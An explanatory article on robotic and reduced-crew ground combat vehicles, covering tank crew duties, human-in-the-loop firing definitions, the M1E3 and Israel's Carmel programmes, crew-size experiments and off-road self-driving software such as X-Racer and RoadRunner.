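# Robotic and reduced-crew ground combat vehicles: self-driving, threat ranking and safety

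## What are robotic and reduced-crew combat vehicles?

A robotic combat vehicle is a military land vehicle that goes into battle with nobody aboard. A person drives it over a data link, its own software drives it, or the two share the driving. The general name for such machines, armed or not, is uncrewed ground vehicle (UGV). A reduced-crew vehicle carries fewer soldiers than its predecessors, usually two or three instead of four. In both, software or machinery takes over tasks that soldiers used to do, such as driving, watching for threats and aiming.

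On October 1, 2026, the US Army's acting secretary, Adam Telle, ordered faster fielding of autonomous combat vehicles, along with robotic systems for breaching, reconnaissance and fire support, by fiscal year 2028, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. To carry out that order, people or machines will still have to do the work that tank crews do now.

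### The four jobs in a tank

In the American M1 Abrams, the driver sits apart from the other three crew members, steers with a motorcycle-style handlebar and sees out through three periscopes. The others work in the turret, with the loader on the left, the gunner at the front right and the commander behind the gunner, according to HowStuffWorks. Their duties appear in the U.S. Army's *ATP 3-20.15* (2012), a manual for tank platoons.

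The commander directs the tank's movement, navigates, calls for artillery, sends reports and controls the tank's fire, which includes swinging the gun roughly towards a target and giving the order to shoot. The gunner searches for targets, aims and fires the main gun and the machine gun mounted beside it, and stands in for the commander when necessary. The driver moves and stops the tank and keeps its place in the formation, while looking for covered spots to drive quickly to if someone opens fire.

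A machine can load the gun, but that is only part of the loader's job. The loader also looks after the radios, fires a separate machine gun, guards the rear, watches for aircraft and anti-tank missiles, and helps the driver hold position. The U.S. Army advises platoon leaders to consider giving this seat to their second most experienced soldier, because the loader is well placed to look around and follow the digital displays. The driver also scans for targets and watches where the rounds land. Removing one crew member therefore leaves fewer people to keep watch and do manual work, and designers have to reassign that soldier's side duties as well as the main job.

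### The steps of an engagement

An engagement, meaning one exchange with one target, has six steps:

1. Detect: someone notices that something is there.
2. Identify: someone works out what it is and whether it is hostile.
3. Decide: someone chooses whether to shoot, with which weapon, and at what first.
4. Aim.
5. Fire.
6. Assess: someone checks whether the target is out of action or needs another round.

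American soldiers learn a five-step version, DIDEA (detect, identify, decide, engage, assess), which the blog essay *How Will You Take the Shot?* explains. Splitting "engage" into aiming and firing is useful here because aiming has been automated much further than firing.

In an Abrams, different crew members carry out these steps and coordinate by voice. The gunner finds a target and calls out what it is and how far away it is. The loader calls "up" when the gun is ready. The commander weighs the gunner's report, looks at the target and says "fire". This is a shortened version of the drill in the U.S. Army's *Training Circular 3-20.31-120 Gunnery* (2025), an article that introduces the new tank gunnery manual. Software already does much of the aiming, although the Abrams is not considered a robot. Once the gunner has measured the range with a laser, the fire-control system calculates where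 the gun must point and moves it there.

To pass one of the new training exercises, a crew must knock out four targets in under 57 seconds when defending, or 59 seconds when attacking, which leaves around 14 seconds to complete the whole sequence for each target. The U.S. Army article also criticizes units whose sloppy fire commands add "one or two additional seconds" to a kill. Any machine that helps with these steps has to work at that speed.

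### Autonomy belongs to functions

Autonomy is a property of a function, such as driving or aiming, so a vehicle can be autonomous in one function and not in another. The US Army once planned a 2.5-ton armed robot, the ARV-A(L), whose navigation software would have followed a route and avoided obstacles with little human help, while soldiers operated its weapons remotely over a network. In a vehicle with the reverse arrangement, a soldier would steer with a joystick while software in the turret picked out a moving truck and kept the gun on it. Calling either vehicle as a whole "autonomous" would hide the fact that software is much closer to the decision to kill in the second.

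Four terms describe how people and software divide the work, and they keep the same meaning throughout.

Remote control means a person continuously steers or aims the vehicle over a data link. It stops working as soon as the link fails, which can happen because of jamming, a hill or a severed cable. This failure is called a lost link.

Supervised autonomy means that software carries out a task while a person watches and can intervene. The task can be as simple as following the truck in front. Since the supervisor does not have to steer, one person might oversee several vehicles, at least while nothing goes wrong.

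The terms "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" apply only to firing. With a human in the loop, the weapon does not fire until a person acts, while with a human on the loop, it fires unless a person stops it. If the person does nothing, perhaps because of distraction, injury or a lost link, only the weapon with a human on the loop fires. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) adds a third category, "human out of the loop", for a weapon that selects and attacks targets with no further human involvement once someone has switched it on.

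Which of these applies depends on more than hardware. The US company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, yet its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final call on each target, which puts the operator in the loop. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* uses the case to argue that an army's choices matter as much as engineering. The same would hold for a tracked vehicle with a gun turret. A brochure is therefore weak evidence of how soldiers will use a vehicle, and an army could change the operator's role in the middle of a war without modifying the vehicle.

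### A two-second approval

These definitions can be hard to apply. Suppose a vehicle's software detects something, labels it an enemy armoured vehicle, turns the gun towards it and draws a box around it on a soldier's screen. The soldier has two seconds to respond. If the proposal to fire lapses when the time runs out, the soldier is in the loop, because the gun cannot fire without a human act. If the gun fires instead, the soldier is on the loop and can only use the button on the screen to veto the shot.

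The version in which the proposal lapses would count as semi-autonomous under the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets American policy. Software may find, track and identify possible targets, cue them to an operator and even time the shot, provided that the operator keeps control over the decision to select each target. The definition sets no minimum time for that decision, and neither do the standards of other governments. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists several of these standards: "appropriate human oversight" in Britain, "appropriate levels of judgment and care" in NATO, and "meaningful human control" in a joint statement by 42 states in September 2025. The American wording may change, because the White House ordered an update of the directive on June 5, 2026. The order prompted a worried letter from Senator Gallego (2026)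 to the defence secretary.

Ordinary tank gunnery gives some support both for and against the view that two seconds is too short to count as a decision. A human commander also approves someone else's proposal, the gunner's, and Army trainers think a second or two is well worth saving. But that commander has usually been studying the same ground for a while through a separate sight, and knows how good the gunner is. A soldier who glances up to find a box on a screen has to detect, identify and decide in the same two seconds.

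Another defence of quick approval rests on American policy, which asks for human judgement over the use of force. The Congressional Research Service distinguishes this from manual control, because it covers the broader choice of how, when, where and why to use a weapon. Under this reading, most of the judgement comes before the system presents a target for approval, when a commander decides to switch it on in a particular place and time. This defence is stronger in an empty desert than in a town, where the commander cannot know who or what the weapon will encounter hours later. "In the loop" guarantees only that a human act comes before the shot. Measuring how much thought goes into that act requires experiments on people.

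### The main classes of vehicle

Five classes cover most of what armies have built or plan to build.

| Class | People aboard | Typical work | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small carriers | None | Supplies, ammunition, wounded soldiers | Multi-Utility Tactical Transport (US) |
| Armed light vehicles | None | Guarding a position, supporting infantry with a machine gun or grenade launcher | Droid TW 12.7 (Ukraine) |
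| Tank-sized robots | None | Scouting and fighting ahead of crewed vehicles | Black Knight prototype (US) |
| Optionally crewed vehicles | A crew or nobody | Ordinary duties with a crew, the most dangerous ones without | Strykers with a self-driving kit, in US tests |
| Crewed tanks with automated functions | Usually two to four | The work of a tank, with machines doing part of the crew's job | M1E3 (US), Carmel (Israel) |

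"Tank-sized" overstates the Black Knight's size. It looked like a tank and carried a cannon in a turret, but it weighed about 12 tons, a fraction of the weight of an Abrams. The classes also overlap, since a carrier becomes an armed light vehicle when a machine gun is mounted on it. In the 2000s, for example, the US Army planned a family of vehicles that would use one six-wheeled chassis for hauling equipment, clearing mines and carrying weapons.

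The consequences of a mistake depend on the vehicle's size and armament. If a small carrier drives into a ditch, a platoon may go without water for a night. A 12-ton vehicle that makes the same sort of error near infantry can crush someone, and a wrong identification matters far more if the vehicle is armed. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons does not cover unarmed vehicles, however much of the driving they do themselves.

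### From the teletank to Future Combat Systems

Radio control of land vehicles is older than the tank. The Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres Quevedo tried it on a tricycle in 1904. In the 1930s Soviet engineers fitted light tanks, most of them T-26s, with hydraulics and radio receivers, and the Red Army sent two battalions of these "teletanks" against Finland in the Winter War of 1939–40. An operator could steer one from more than a kilometre away by pressing buttons, and could fire its machine gun or flamethrower. According to Popular Science's *Tale of the Teletank*, a tank that went out of radio range stopped after half a minute and waited with its engine running until contact returned. The tank sent back no pictures or sound, so the operator had to watch it, usually from a crewed T-26 following behind. As a result, its driving over rough ground was halting and imprecise.

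Each robot therefore required a second tank and its crew. A Soviet report from early 1941 found the control equipment prohibitively expensive even before counting the price of the two tanks, according to The National Interest's *Russia Tried to Conquer Finland with Flamethrower Robot Tanks*. Other converted vehicles had struggled with the terrain in trials. Teletanks seem to have remained in use after the peace of March 1940, where Popular Science ends their story. The National Interest's *In the 1930s Nations were Experimenting with Radio-Controlled Tanks* places the last reported use at Sevastopol in spring 1942, when a Soviet officer packed six tiny tanks with explosives and sent them out on control cables. Two reached their targets, anti-tank fire destroyed two, and machine-gun fire cut the cables of the other two, which then blew themselves up.

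The teletank could not sense the ground for itself, a problem the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) spent decades on. Around 1985 it demonstrated the Autonomous Land Vehicle, the first UGV to navigate by itself on and off roads at useful speeds. Crusher followed in 2006, a vehicle of about six tonnes that Carnegie Mellon University built for DARPA with no driving controls on board. It travelled between satellite-navigation waypoints and continually looked for the fastest and easiest path, going around objects taller, or gorges deeper, than about 1.8 metres. People could also drive it with a video-game controller, using camera images sent along a kilometre of optical fibre. DARPA meant it as a test bed and had no plans to put it into service. In the same years, BAE Systems built the Black Knight, which could plan a route, avoid obstacles and turn its own turret. Its weakest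 point was the radio link, and in trials it still took three people to run (an operator, a mission commander, and a safety officer with an emergency stop).

The US Army tried to buy robots in quantity through Future Combat Systems, a vast programme to re-equip its brigades with networked vehicles. In 2002 Carnegie Mellon engineers, working with Boeing on an early six-wheeled prototype, thought an armed vehicle could be in service by 2008. In December 2009 the Army cancelled the transport and mine-clearing versions of its six-wheeled robot but kept the armed one, the ARV-A(L), and its navigation system. A design review in 2010 found that the navigation system met 95 per cent of its requirements and was ready for prototypes. In July 2011, months before the first prototypes were due, the Army cancelled both the armed robot and the navigation system, concluding that the work "did not warrant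 continued investment".

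## How can a tank run with three soldiers, or two?

Each soldier in a tank needs room to sit, reach the controls and survive a hit, and armour has to surround that room. Armour is heavy, so removing one person or moving the crew closer together can save weight by shrinking the space to be protected. *Crew Performance Requirements for Emerging Armor Weapons Systems* (Campbell, Taylor and Campbell, 1982), a report for the US Army, lists further gains from smaller crews: a lower profile that is harder to hit, less fuel use, cheaper production and training, easier transport by air, and fewer people at risk in each vehicle.

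Trained soldiers are also in limited supply. An American armoured brigade has 87 Abrams tanks, and the Army has 16 such brigades, five of them in the National Guard, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army’s M-1E3 Abrams Tank Modernization Program* (2026). Taking one soldier out of each tank would free 87 posts per brigade and 1,392 in total if new tanks replace old ones one for one, which is still uncertain.

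A smaller crew does not guarantee a lighter vehicle. The XM30, the US Army's planned successor to the Bradley infantry fighting vehicle, has a crew of two instead of the Bradley's three. Yet both competing prototypes weigh around 50 tons, compared with 40 for the Bradley, according to The Vanguard USA's *XM30 Bradley replacement prototypes reach Army testers*. They also carry a much bigger cannon. Designers often want to use the weight they save for more firepower or protection.

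### What takes over each job

The loader's main job is the easiest to mechanize. An autoloader is a powered magazine with a ramming arm. The crew picks a type of ammunition, the magazine brings a round to the back of the gun, and the arm pushes it in. Soviet, Russian and Chinese tanks have typically had autoloaders, while the US and many other Western armies have avoided them (Trevithick, 2026, *M1E3 Next-Gen Abrams Tank Production Could Begin Next Year*). Part of the resistance is practical. *What size crew do these tanks really need?*, a popular article from We Are The Mighty, argues that a 19-year-old soldier is easier to look after than a loading machine. An autoloader also does none of the loader's other duties.

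An autoloader lets the whole crew leave the turret, since nobody has to stand beside the gun to load it. The gunner loses little by moving down into the hull, because a computer already points the gun and a screen anywhere in the vehicle can show the view through the sight.

The commander gives up more by moving into the hull. Tank commanders spend much of their time with their heads out of an open hatch, and Minkov, Brickner and colleagues (2013) write in *Future Combat Vehicle (FCV)*, a paper from the Israeli army's battle laboratory, that this still gives the sharpest and widest view. A commander in the turret also faces the same way as the gun, which makes it easier to stay oriented. But this arrangement exposes the commander to enemy fire and requires a huge, heavy turret. In a hull-only layout, cameras around the vehicle replace the open hatch and feed screens or a helmet display, so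 the crew can see outside with every hatch shut.

Replacing the driver requires software that can steer the vehicle cross-country. The American designs all still have a human driver and add aids such as obstacle warnings and automatic steering between waypoints.

In a three-person tank, a machine loads the gun, and the driver, gunner and commander all keep their jobs. Going down to two soldiers also removes one person's attention. According to Breaking Defense's *Two Men & A Bot*, combat since 1940 has shown that effective vehicles needed one person watching the path ahead, one concentrating on the current target, and one looking in every direction for the next target or threat, and that smaller crews were easily overwhelmed.

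### The M1E3 Abrams

The US Army's next tank, the M1E3, makes the smaller of these two changes. In September 2023 the Army dropped a further upgrade of the current Abrams because it would have added weight. *Army unveils a sneak peek of the Abrams tank prototype, M1E3* (Sampson, 2026) quotes Major General Glenn Dean, then responsible for the Army's ground combat vehicles, as saying that the tank "can no longer grow its capabilities without adding weight". The newest version in service weighs 78 tons, and the Army wants the M1E3 to weigh about 60, or 23 per cent less.

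All three soldiers in the new Abrams sit in the front of the hull and operate the turret remotely. With nobody in the turret, a much smaller space needs the thickest armour, as the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Radikális fogyókúrára fogták az Egyesült Államok legendás harckocsiját* (2026) explains. Photographs of the early prototype show two forward-opening hatches on the hull, where older Abrams tanks have one above the driver. The main gun is still a 120 mm smoothbore, though the Army has not decided on the final armament.

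A second, smaller weapon mount on the turret roof replaces the loader's machine gun. It carries a machine gun, a grenade launcher and an anti-tank missile, all of which the crew can fire from inside. Cameras around the hull and turret, together with a stabilized day-and-infrared sight, replace some of the loader's lookout work. A new hybrid diesel engine supplies electricity for the screens and sensors. The Army expects it to burn 40 to 50 per cent less fuel than the old gas turbine, and the crew will be able to keep watch quietly with the engine off.

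The driver steers with a device that resembles a video-game controller. General Randy George, then the Army's chief of staff, called the compartment a "Formula One cockpit", according to Seck (2026), in *Army’s next-gen tank has ‘Formula 1’ cockpit, top general says*. Colonel Ryan Howell, who manages the programme, has said that a young soldier can now learn to drive the tank in 30 seconds instead of days or weeks. That may be true of the controls, but soldiers will need longer to learn to keep formation at night or find cover under fire.

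The technology companies Anduril and Applied Intuition are developing the tank's autonomy software, according to Defense Daily's *Army To Begin Testing M1E3 Abrams This Summer, Eyes Potential Production Start* (2026). The Army has said little about which tasks that software will perform, and nothing published suggests that the three-person crew depends on it.

The autoloader has been a harder problem. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Army expected its integration to take extra time because of development difficulties. An autoloader failure matters more with an empty turret than in a conventional tank, where a soldier could load by hand, because nobody can reach the gun from inside. If the crew cannot clear a jam remotely, someone has to go outside or the gun cannot fire.

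The Army first planned to field the M1E3 in 2030 and then sped up the programme. It received the first prototype in December 2025 and showed an early version at the Detroit Auto Show in January 2026. In March its acquisition chief, Brent Ingraham, said units would start testing prototypes that summer or in early autumn, and that he hoped production would follow about a year after the tests. In August the Iron Horse brigade was still waiting for its tanks, according to Breaking Defense's *Army’s Iron Horse brigade prepares to test M1E3, XM30 prototypes* (2026). By October, Portfolio gave the end of the year as the delivery date for the first four.

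Those four will go to the 1st Cavalry Division at Fort Hood, Texas, whose soldiers will assess the tanks' firepower, mobility, supply needs and communications until March 2027, partly at the National Training Center in California. The tanks are transitional vehicles that lack several of the final components, as Chomsky reports in *U.S. Army plans early delivery of transitional M1E3 Abrams prototypes*. The Army has not yet published any results from soldiers' tests. The brigade's commander, Colonel Todd Hertling, has called the uncrewed turret a "game changer" that should let three soldiers work more effectively than four, but his brigade had not yet received any of the tanks when he said this.

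Russia was first to use this layout, in the T-14 Armata, which appeared in public in 2015. It also puts three soldiers in the hull beneath an uncrewed turret, and Trevithick sees broad similarities between its crew compartment and the M1E3's. Russia has used the T-14 too little for its service record to settle much. China's Type 100, which the Chinese army paraded in Beijing in September 2025, also has an uncrewed turret with the crew in the hull. Russia, China and the United States have chosen similar layouts, but none has shown in sustained combat how well a crew fights from one.

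### Israel's Carmel

Israel's Carmel programme, which Shephard Media's *Israel bets on AI with Carmel* dates to 2016, aims to cut the crew of vehicles such as the Merkava tank from four to two and let the crew fight with the hatches closed. According to the defence publisher Janes, the vehicle would drive itself, detect threats in real time and make recommendations to the crew.

On August 4, 2019, the Israeli defence ministry unveiled three rival prototypes, each of which had to give two people behind armour enough awareness of their surroundings. JNS, an Israel-focused news agency, reported that Elbit Systems built its version around a helmet called Iron Vision, which the company said would speed up the crew's decisions and make engagements faster and more accurate. JNS also described Rafael's "transparent cockpit", which had augmented-reality displays that mark enemy targets and distinguish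 them from friendly forces, and software that plans missions by itself. In the Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) version, two people shared the work with automatic and autonomous systems.

The ministry chose IAI in October 2021 to lead the next phase, after what the company described as a successful live demonstration of a two-person vehicle with closed hatches. In a press release carried by Joint Forces News (2021), IAI said it had proven that such a crew could cope with existing and future threats. A company's account of its own demonstration is weak support for such a broad claim, and the announcement included no scores or comparison with a four-person crew. IAI also sought an American partner to compete for a similar US programme, according to Janes' *AUSA 2021* (2021).

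The second phase focused on the formation rather than the single vehicle. IAI was to present its technology on an existing tracked vehicle by mid-2022, and various army units were then to test it in the field. In November 2022 a member of the ministry's team told a conference that the first phase had been about whether two people could operate a vehicle under armour at all. Janes reported that for the second phase the ministry planned to fit an Eitan, a wheeled armoured vehicle, with one panoramic screen at the front and four separate operator stations. Little information about the programme has been made public since then, and its present status is unclear.

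The programme's move from two seats to four stations is not necessarily a retreat from the two-person crew, since the extra operators could be there to run other vehicles in the formation. But an earlier Israeli experiment had already found that two people were enough only until they had to command a formation.

### Experiments with smaller crews

Before Carmel began, Minkov and colleagues compared simulators of a two-person tank and an existing four-person one. In the two-person version, a "commander" and a "warrior" sat side by side at identical workstations in a mock-up of the hull. Five screens gave each of them a 150-degree view of the outside, which they could turn to the sides or rear. Detection software marked possible targets on the screens, but the crew had to identify each object themselves.

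Four crews of experienced tank soldiers took part, two in each of two experiments. Crews spent half of each five-day experiment on test missions in towns, countryside and open ground. They performed every mission in both simulators, in a balanced order, with small changes so that they could not rely on remembering where the enemy was. The researchers counted targets detected and destroyed, hits by the enemy, collisions and rollovers, while a senior officer watched for signs of overload.

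In the first experiment each vehicle fought alone, and the two types performed about equally well. A test with two crews could easily miss a real difference, so the researchers went too far in concluding that the smaller crew did no harm to overall performance. The paper omits the detailed figures because of security rules, so outsiders cannot judge how close the results were. The researchers count eight participants in four crews, or two soldiers per crew, but do not say who filled the other seats in the four-person simulator.

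Both types of crew began to lose track of the situation when more than two things happened at once, and they had to repeat messages. The hull hid the ground around it, so the two-person crews hit nearby obstacles. They also sometimes misjudged slopes and rolled over. For the second experiment, the researchers added an overhead view and a tilt warning, and the collisions and rollovers stopped. However, the overhead view assumed technology that did not exist yet.

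In the second experiment, the commander also had to command another tank. Crews destroyed an average of 43 per cent of targets from the four-person tank and 27 per cent from the two-person tank. Commanders who attended to one tank neglected the other. Two crews are again a very small sample, but the size of the gap is consistent with the observer's account of how it arose. Minkov and colleagues proposed either more automation for commanders or a third crew member. Someone in every platoon has to command the other tanks, so an army of two-person vehicles would need a solution for at least some of them.

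The American evidence is older and relies more on opinion. Campbell and colleagues hoped to run extensive field comparisons on a 19-ton experimental tank with an autoloader, which two or three soldiers could operate, but the tank was in use for other tests. They ran only two small trials. In one, two crews drove a one-mile course with two and then three soldiers at work, with hatches open and closed. In the other, nine crews of two, three or four did routine maintenance checks on an older tank. The rest of their evidence came from questionnaires answered by 40 experienced gunners and commanders and by the 15 soldiers who had crewed the experimental tank.

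The researchers concluded that three soldiers might be ample in a well-automated vehicle, and perhaps better than four. They thought two would be too few, and would somewhat reduce effectiveness and the crew's confidence. They wrote that the lack of good performance data had weakened the work. Their respondents were also judging the automation of around 1980, so the conclusion about two-person crews deserves less weight now than the reasons behind it.

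By 2020 the US Army believed that technology had made that verdict out of date. It had modified Bradleys to run with a gunner and a driver but no separate commander, and tested them in simulation and in the field at Fort Carson, Colorado. Brigadier General Ross Coffman, who led the modernization of its armoured vehicles, told Breaking Defense that these crews could manoeuvre around obstacles, watch for threats and engage targets without being overwhelmed. He credited a "virtual crewmember", software that did part of the driving, gunning and commanding. The Army then added a two-soldier crew to its draft requirements for the Bradley's successor, something it had not required a year earlier.

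Coffman gave no scores, and manufacturers were sceptical. One industry source predicted that two people would be overwhelmed with decisions however much AI the Army added. Another thought the requirement was risky but achievable with enough time and money. General Dynamics' own 2019 prototype had a crew of three, with the option of dropping to two as automation improved.

The Army kept the requirement for the XM30, but the two soldiers in the prototypes are a commander and a driver, whereas the Fort Carson crews were a gunner and a driver. This leaves the gunner's work to be shared between people and machines. General Dynamics expected soldiers to start operating its prototypes in mock battles and live firing in late November or December 2026, according to Defense Daily's *GD To Deliver All XM30 Prototypes By Late November*. Those trials could finish by March 2027 and, if the Army publishes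 the results, should give much better evidence on two-person crews than anything above.

### Fewer eyes and fewer hands

The experiments mostly measured short missions, but much of the case for a larger crew concerns the hours between fights. Suppose a stationary tank always needs one person awake and on watch. Each soldier then stands watch for six hours a day in a crew of four, eight in a crew of three and twelve in a crew of two. The crew also needs time to refuel the vehicle, repair tracks and eat. If two people must be on watch at the same time, neither member of a two-person crew can sleep during that watch.

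Campbell and colleagues already considered this question vital because they expected future combat to run for 24 or 48 hours or longer without a break. *The Impact of the Human Dimension on a Three-Man-Crew Tank*, a US Army monograph by Tibbetts, examined even the three-person tank under continuous operations and recommended involving soldiers earlier in developing new systems. The Israeli simulator days did not test continuous operations, since the participants worked ordinary full days and had no tank to maintain.

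Tanks rarely operate alone, which eases the problem. Vehicles in a platoon can share the watch, although a four-tank platoon of M1E3s will have 12 soldiers instead of 16. An infantry carrier such as the XM30 also carries passengers who can stand guard and help with heavy work, so a crew of two is easier to justify there than in a tank. Armies could attach spare soldiers to tank units for sentry duty and repairs, but that would cancel some of the reduction in personnel, and the spare soldiers would need their own protected vehicle.

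Casualties raise a similar difficulty. A crew of four can still drive, shoot and command after losing one soldier, but in a crew of two the remaining soldier must do everything, probably while also trying to help a wounded comrade. The best answer is the layout of the Israeli workstations, which were identical and side by side, so either soldier could take over any function without moving. The driver of a current Abrams cannot do this. A smaller crew also puts fewer people in danger. However, both soldiers must be competent at nearly everything to take over for each other, and Minkov and colleagues concluded that the "warrior" would need almost all of the commander's skills except command itself. Some of the expected savings in training would therefore disappear.

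Whether a smaller crew sees less is more debatable. Cameras can cover every direction at once, and a crew with good screens may well see more than one using periscopes. But either soldiers or software must still monitor the images. If software does it, the crew's safety depends on how reliably it detects things and whether tired soldiers keep checking its output. Both crews in the Israeli experiments relied on detection aids, and the researchers warned that some of the simulated technology was not yet mature.

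A crew sealed in the hull also depends completely on cameras. Mud, shell fragments or a power failure can blind the crew, and opening a hatch under fire exposes them to the danger the design was supposed to remove. Spare cameras and overlapping views reduce this risk but do not eliminate it. Cameras fixed to the hull shake in time with the soldiers' bodies, which can create false impressions of motion and make people sick. The simulator could not test this effect because it did not move, so Minkov and colleagues asked for trials in a real vehicle, particularly of driving.

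Driving also leaves a two-person crew with the least spare capacity. In the Israeli simulator, the warrior usually drove and navigated, and helped to identify targets when possible. If software can do most of the driving, both crew members can watch and fight most of the time. Where the terrain is too difficult for the software, one of them has to drive, leaving the other alone to search for threats, aim, talk to other vehicles and command.

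## How does a vehicle drive itself off road without satellite navigation?

A small crew can leave more of the driving to software on easy ground than on difficult ground. If nobody is aboard, only a remote operator can take over at the hard parts, and the link to that operator may fail. In both cases the software has to work out where the vehicle is, what lies ahead and how fast it can safely go, often without GPS, whose weak signals an enemy can jam.

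### Why open ground is harder than a road

On paved roads, a self-driving car's software has most of what it needs to determine where the car can go once it has recognized the road surface, the lanes and the other vehicles. *RoadRunner* (Frey, Patel and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with off-road driving, where software must estimate traversability, meaning how risky a patch of ground is for a particular vehicle. A log that stops a buggy may not stop a 12-ton tracked vehicle, and a slope that is safe at walking pace may be dangerous at 10 metres per second (36 km/h).

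Shape alone is a poor guide to whether a vehicle can drive through something. Lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, picks up reflections from blades of tall grass, so a meadow can resemble a solid wall. The grass can also hide a fallen tree. Cameras can recognize plants, but Cai, Everett and colleagues (2022) point out in *Risk-Aware Off-Road Navigation via a Learned Speed Distribution Map* that a label such as "bush" covers some plants that a vehicle can push through, some that slow it and some that stop it.

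Ditches are hard to detect because they don't stick up above the ground. If a sensor is mounted 2 metres above flat ground, its line of sight into a ditch 1 metre wide reaches only the top 7 cm of the far wall from 30 metres away, and only the top 20 cm from 10 metres. Until the vehicle is close, the ditch is little more than a small gap in the data. The far side of a hilltop is also hidden until the vehicle reaches the crest.

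Mud and loose soil reduce grip, so a vehicle may brake or turn differently than the software predicted. Dust, fog and rain degrade the sensor data. Detailed maps help less than they do in a city, because the seasons and shelling change the ground.

Earlier robots avoided part of the problem by using satellite navigation. According to Frey and colleagues, two teams in the DARPA Grand Challenge, a pair of desert races for driverless vehicles in 2004 and 2005, showed that a vehicle could drive itself over long distances, but only on carefully planned routes with GPS guidance.

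### From sensors to steering

Driving software works through a chain of steps many times a second. One of the best-documented examples is X-Racer, which NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) developed for a modified Polaris RZR, a light off-road vehicle. X-Racer uses four cameras and three lidars, and can drive the vehicle at up to 15 m/s.

The vehicle first has to estimate its position. An inertial sensor measures acceleration and rotation, but its errors add up quickly. To correct them, the software lines up each new lidar scan with earlier ones and calculates how far the vehicle has moved in between. This method is called lidar-inertial odometry. *AlphaTruck* (Rana, Thorpe and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-fifth-scale vehicle from the University of Texas at Austin and the Army Research Laboratory that produces about 200 position estimates a second this way. Its odometry doesn't use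 cameras, which can also track motion but produce blurred images at speed, or counts of wheel turns, which are misleading when the wheels slip.

Odometry gives a position relative to the starting point, which is enough to steer around a tree. It is less useful for reaching a distant map reference, because small errors accumulate. An error of 1 per cent of the distance travelled would put a vehicle 150 metres off after 15 km. AlphaTruck corrects this drift by matching its scans to an existing map or, if it has none, by using satellite positioning. When GPS fails, it falls back on matching features from its own sensors to aerial images.

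The vehicle next maps its surroundings. X-Racer's detailed map is a block 100 metres long, 100 metres wide and 30 metres high, divided into 20 cm cubes. Lidar measurements show which cubes contain something, and image-recognition software labels the contents with categories such as trail, ground, vegetation and rock. A filter removes reflections that look like dust. The software then flattens the block into a height map and estimates where the ground lies beneath the plants. Its developers also wrote rules for awkward cases, including one that can ignore anything labelled "tree" more than 2.5 metres above the ground, so that the vehicle can drive under branches.

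X-Racer then gives each square of the map a traversability score from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe), which combines the risks from slopes, rough ground, bumps, holes and obstacles. It uses a measure of the same kind as conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst outcomes, because an average of all outcomes can hide serious risks. For example, if a vehicle tries to cross bushes at 5 m/s and gets stuck two times out of ten, its average speed is 4 m/s, which makes the bushes look almost as good as a track. Its average speed in the worst fifth of attempts is zero.

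Cai and colleagues, from MIT and the US Army, combined the two numbers:

risk-adjusted speed = β × (worst-case average) + (1 − β) × (overall average)

The operator can change β without retraining, from 0 to plan on averages alone up to 1 to be very cautious. With β at 0.5, the bushes in the example count as 2 m/s ground. In a detailed simulation, planning with this kind of map improved the rate at which a robot reached its goal by up to 30 per cent compared with a planner that ignored risk.

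Planning happens on several scales. A person or a program first sets waypoints, perhaps from satellite images. In a later version of the JPL system, one planner then plans a path for the next 100 metres and updates it five times a second, while another chooses the steering, throttle and brake commands 20 times a second. The second planner uses a method called model predictive path integral control. The computer generates many random variations of the commands, simulates where each would take the vehicle over the next few seconds, and scores the results for time, risk and smoothness. It averages the variations, giving the best ones the most weight, carries out the first step of the result and starts again. AlphaTruck tries 600 variations up to 50 times a second, simulating two seconds ahead each time.

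In the last step, the vehicle carries out the commands, but by then it has moved from the position the computer used to calculate them. Allowing for this delay made AlphaTruck follow circular paths much more accurately.

The commands must also keep the vehicle upright, because it can roll over even if it avoids every obstacle. Baxter, Epureanu and colleagues (2026), in *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy*, show that many planners treat the ground under the vehicle as a smooth plane. These planners can predict a rollover caused by turning too sharply, but not one caused by driving a wheel into a bank. The researchers, from the University of Michigan and the US Army, built a planner that estimates how much further the vehicle's centre of mass would have to rise before the vehicle tipped over, and avoids paths that use up this margin. On level ground, the margin for their 969 kg test vehicle works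 out at about 26 cm. In 9,900 simulated runs, the vehicle rolled over no more often with the new planner than with the older type, and less often wherever the results clearly differed.

### Learning from hindsight

X-Racer's hand-written rules let people see why it avoided something, but they are slow. More than half a second passes between a sensor reading and a finished traversability map. X-Racer also uses camera data only where lidar has measured something, and lidar points are sparse at long range. RoadRunner, a neural network from JPL and ETH Zurich, replaces the mapping and scoring steps by estimating height and traversability directly from camera images and lidar data.

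Developers usually train such networks on images that people have labelled by hand. RoadRunner instead learned from labels generated from the vehicle's own recordings, which is called self-supervised training. When the vehicle is 50 metres from a cactus, X-Racer may have too few lidar points to recognize a hazard, but a few seconds later the vehicle is beside the cactus and X-Racer has enough. After the drive, a program merges a minute's worth of X-Racer's maps into a best estimate of the terrain and pairs it with what the sensors recorded from further back. The network learns to predict the merged map from the earlier sensor data. New data needs no hand labelling, although people did label images for the recognition software inside X-Racer.

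The researchers collected 16.5 km of driving data near Paso Robles, California, and tested RoadRunner on routes it had not trained on. RoadRunner took about 140 milliseconds (ms), compared with 500 ms for X-Racer. Its mean squared error for traversability was about half of X-Racer's (0.0113 against 0.0216), and its average height error was 24 cm, compared with X-Racer's 33 cm.

RoadRunner did less well on hazards. It flagged only 30 per cent of the squares that the hindsight map marked as hazardous, slightly fewer than X-Racer's 32 per cent. However, 41 per cent of the squares it flagged were hazards, compared with 22 per cent for X-Racer. The vehicle would not necessarily hit the 70 per cent of hazards that RoadRunner missed, because the figures cover the whole 100-metre square, including ground hidden behind trees and hills, and the software checks each spot again as the vehicle approaches.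 On the routes used for training, RoadRunner found 90 per cent of the hazards. The gap suggests that much of what the network had learned did not carry over to the test routes, even though they were nearby and had similar terrain and plants.

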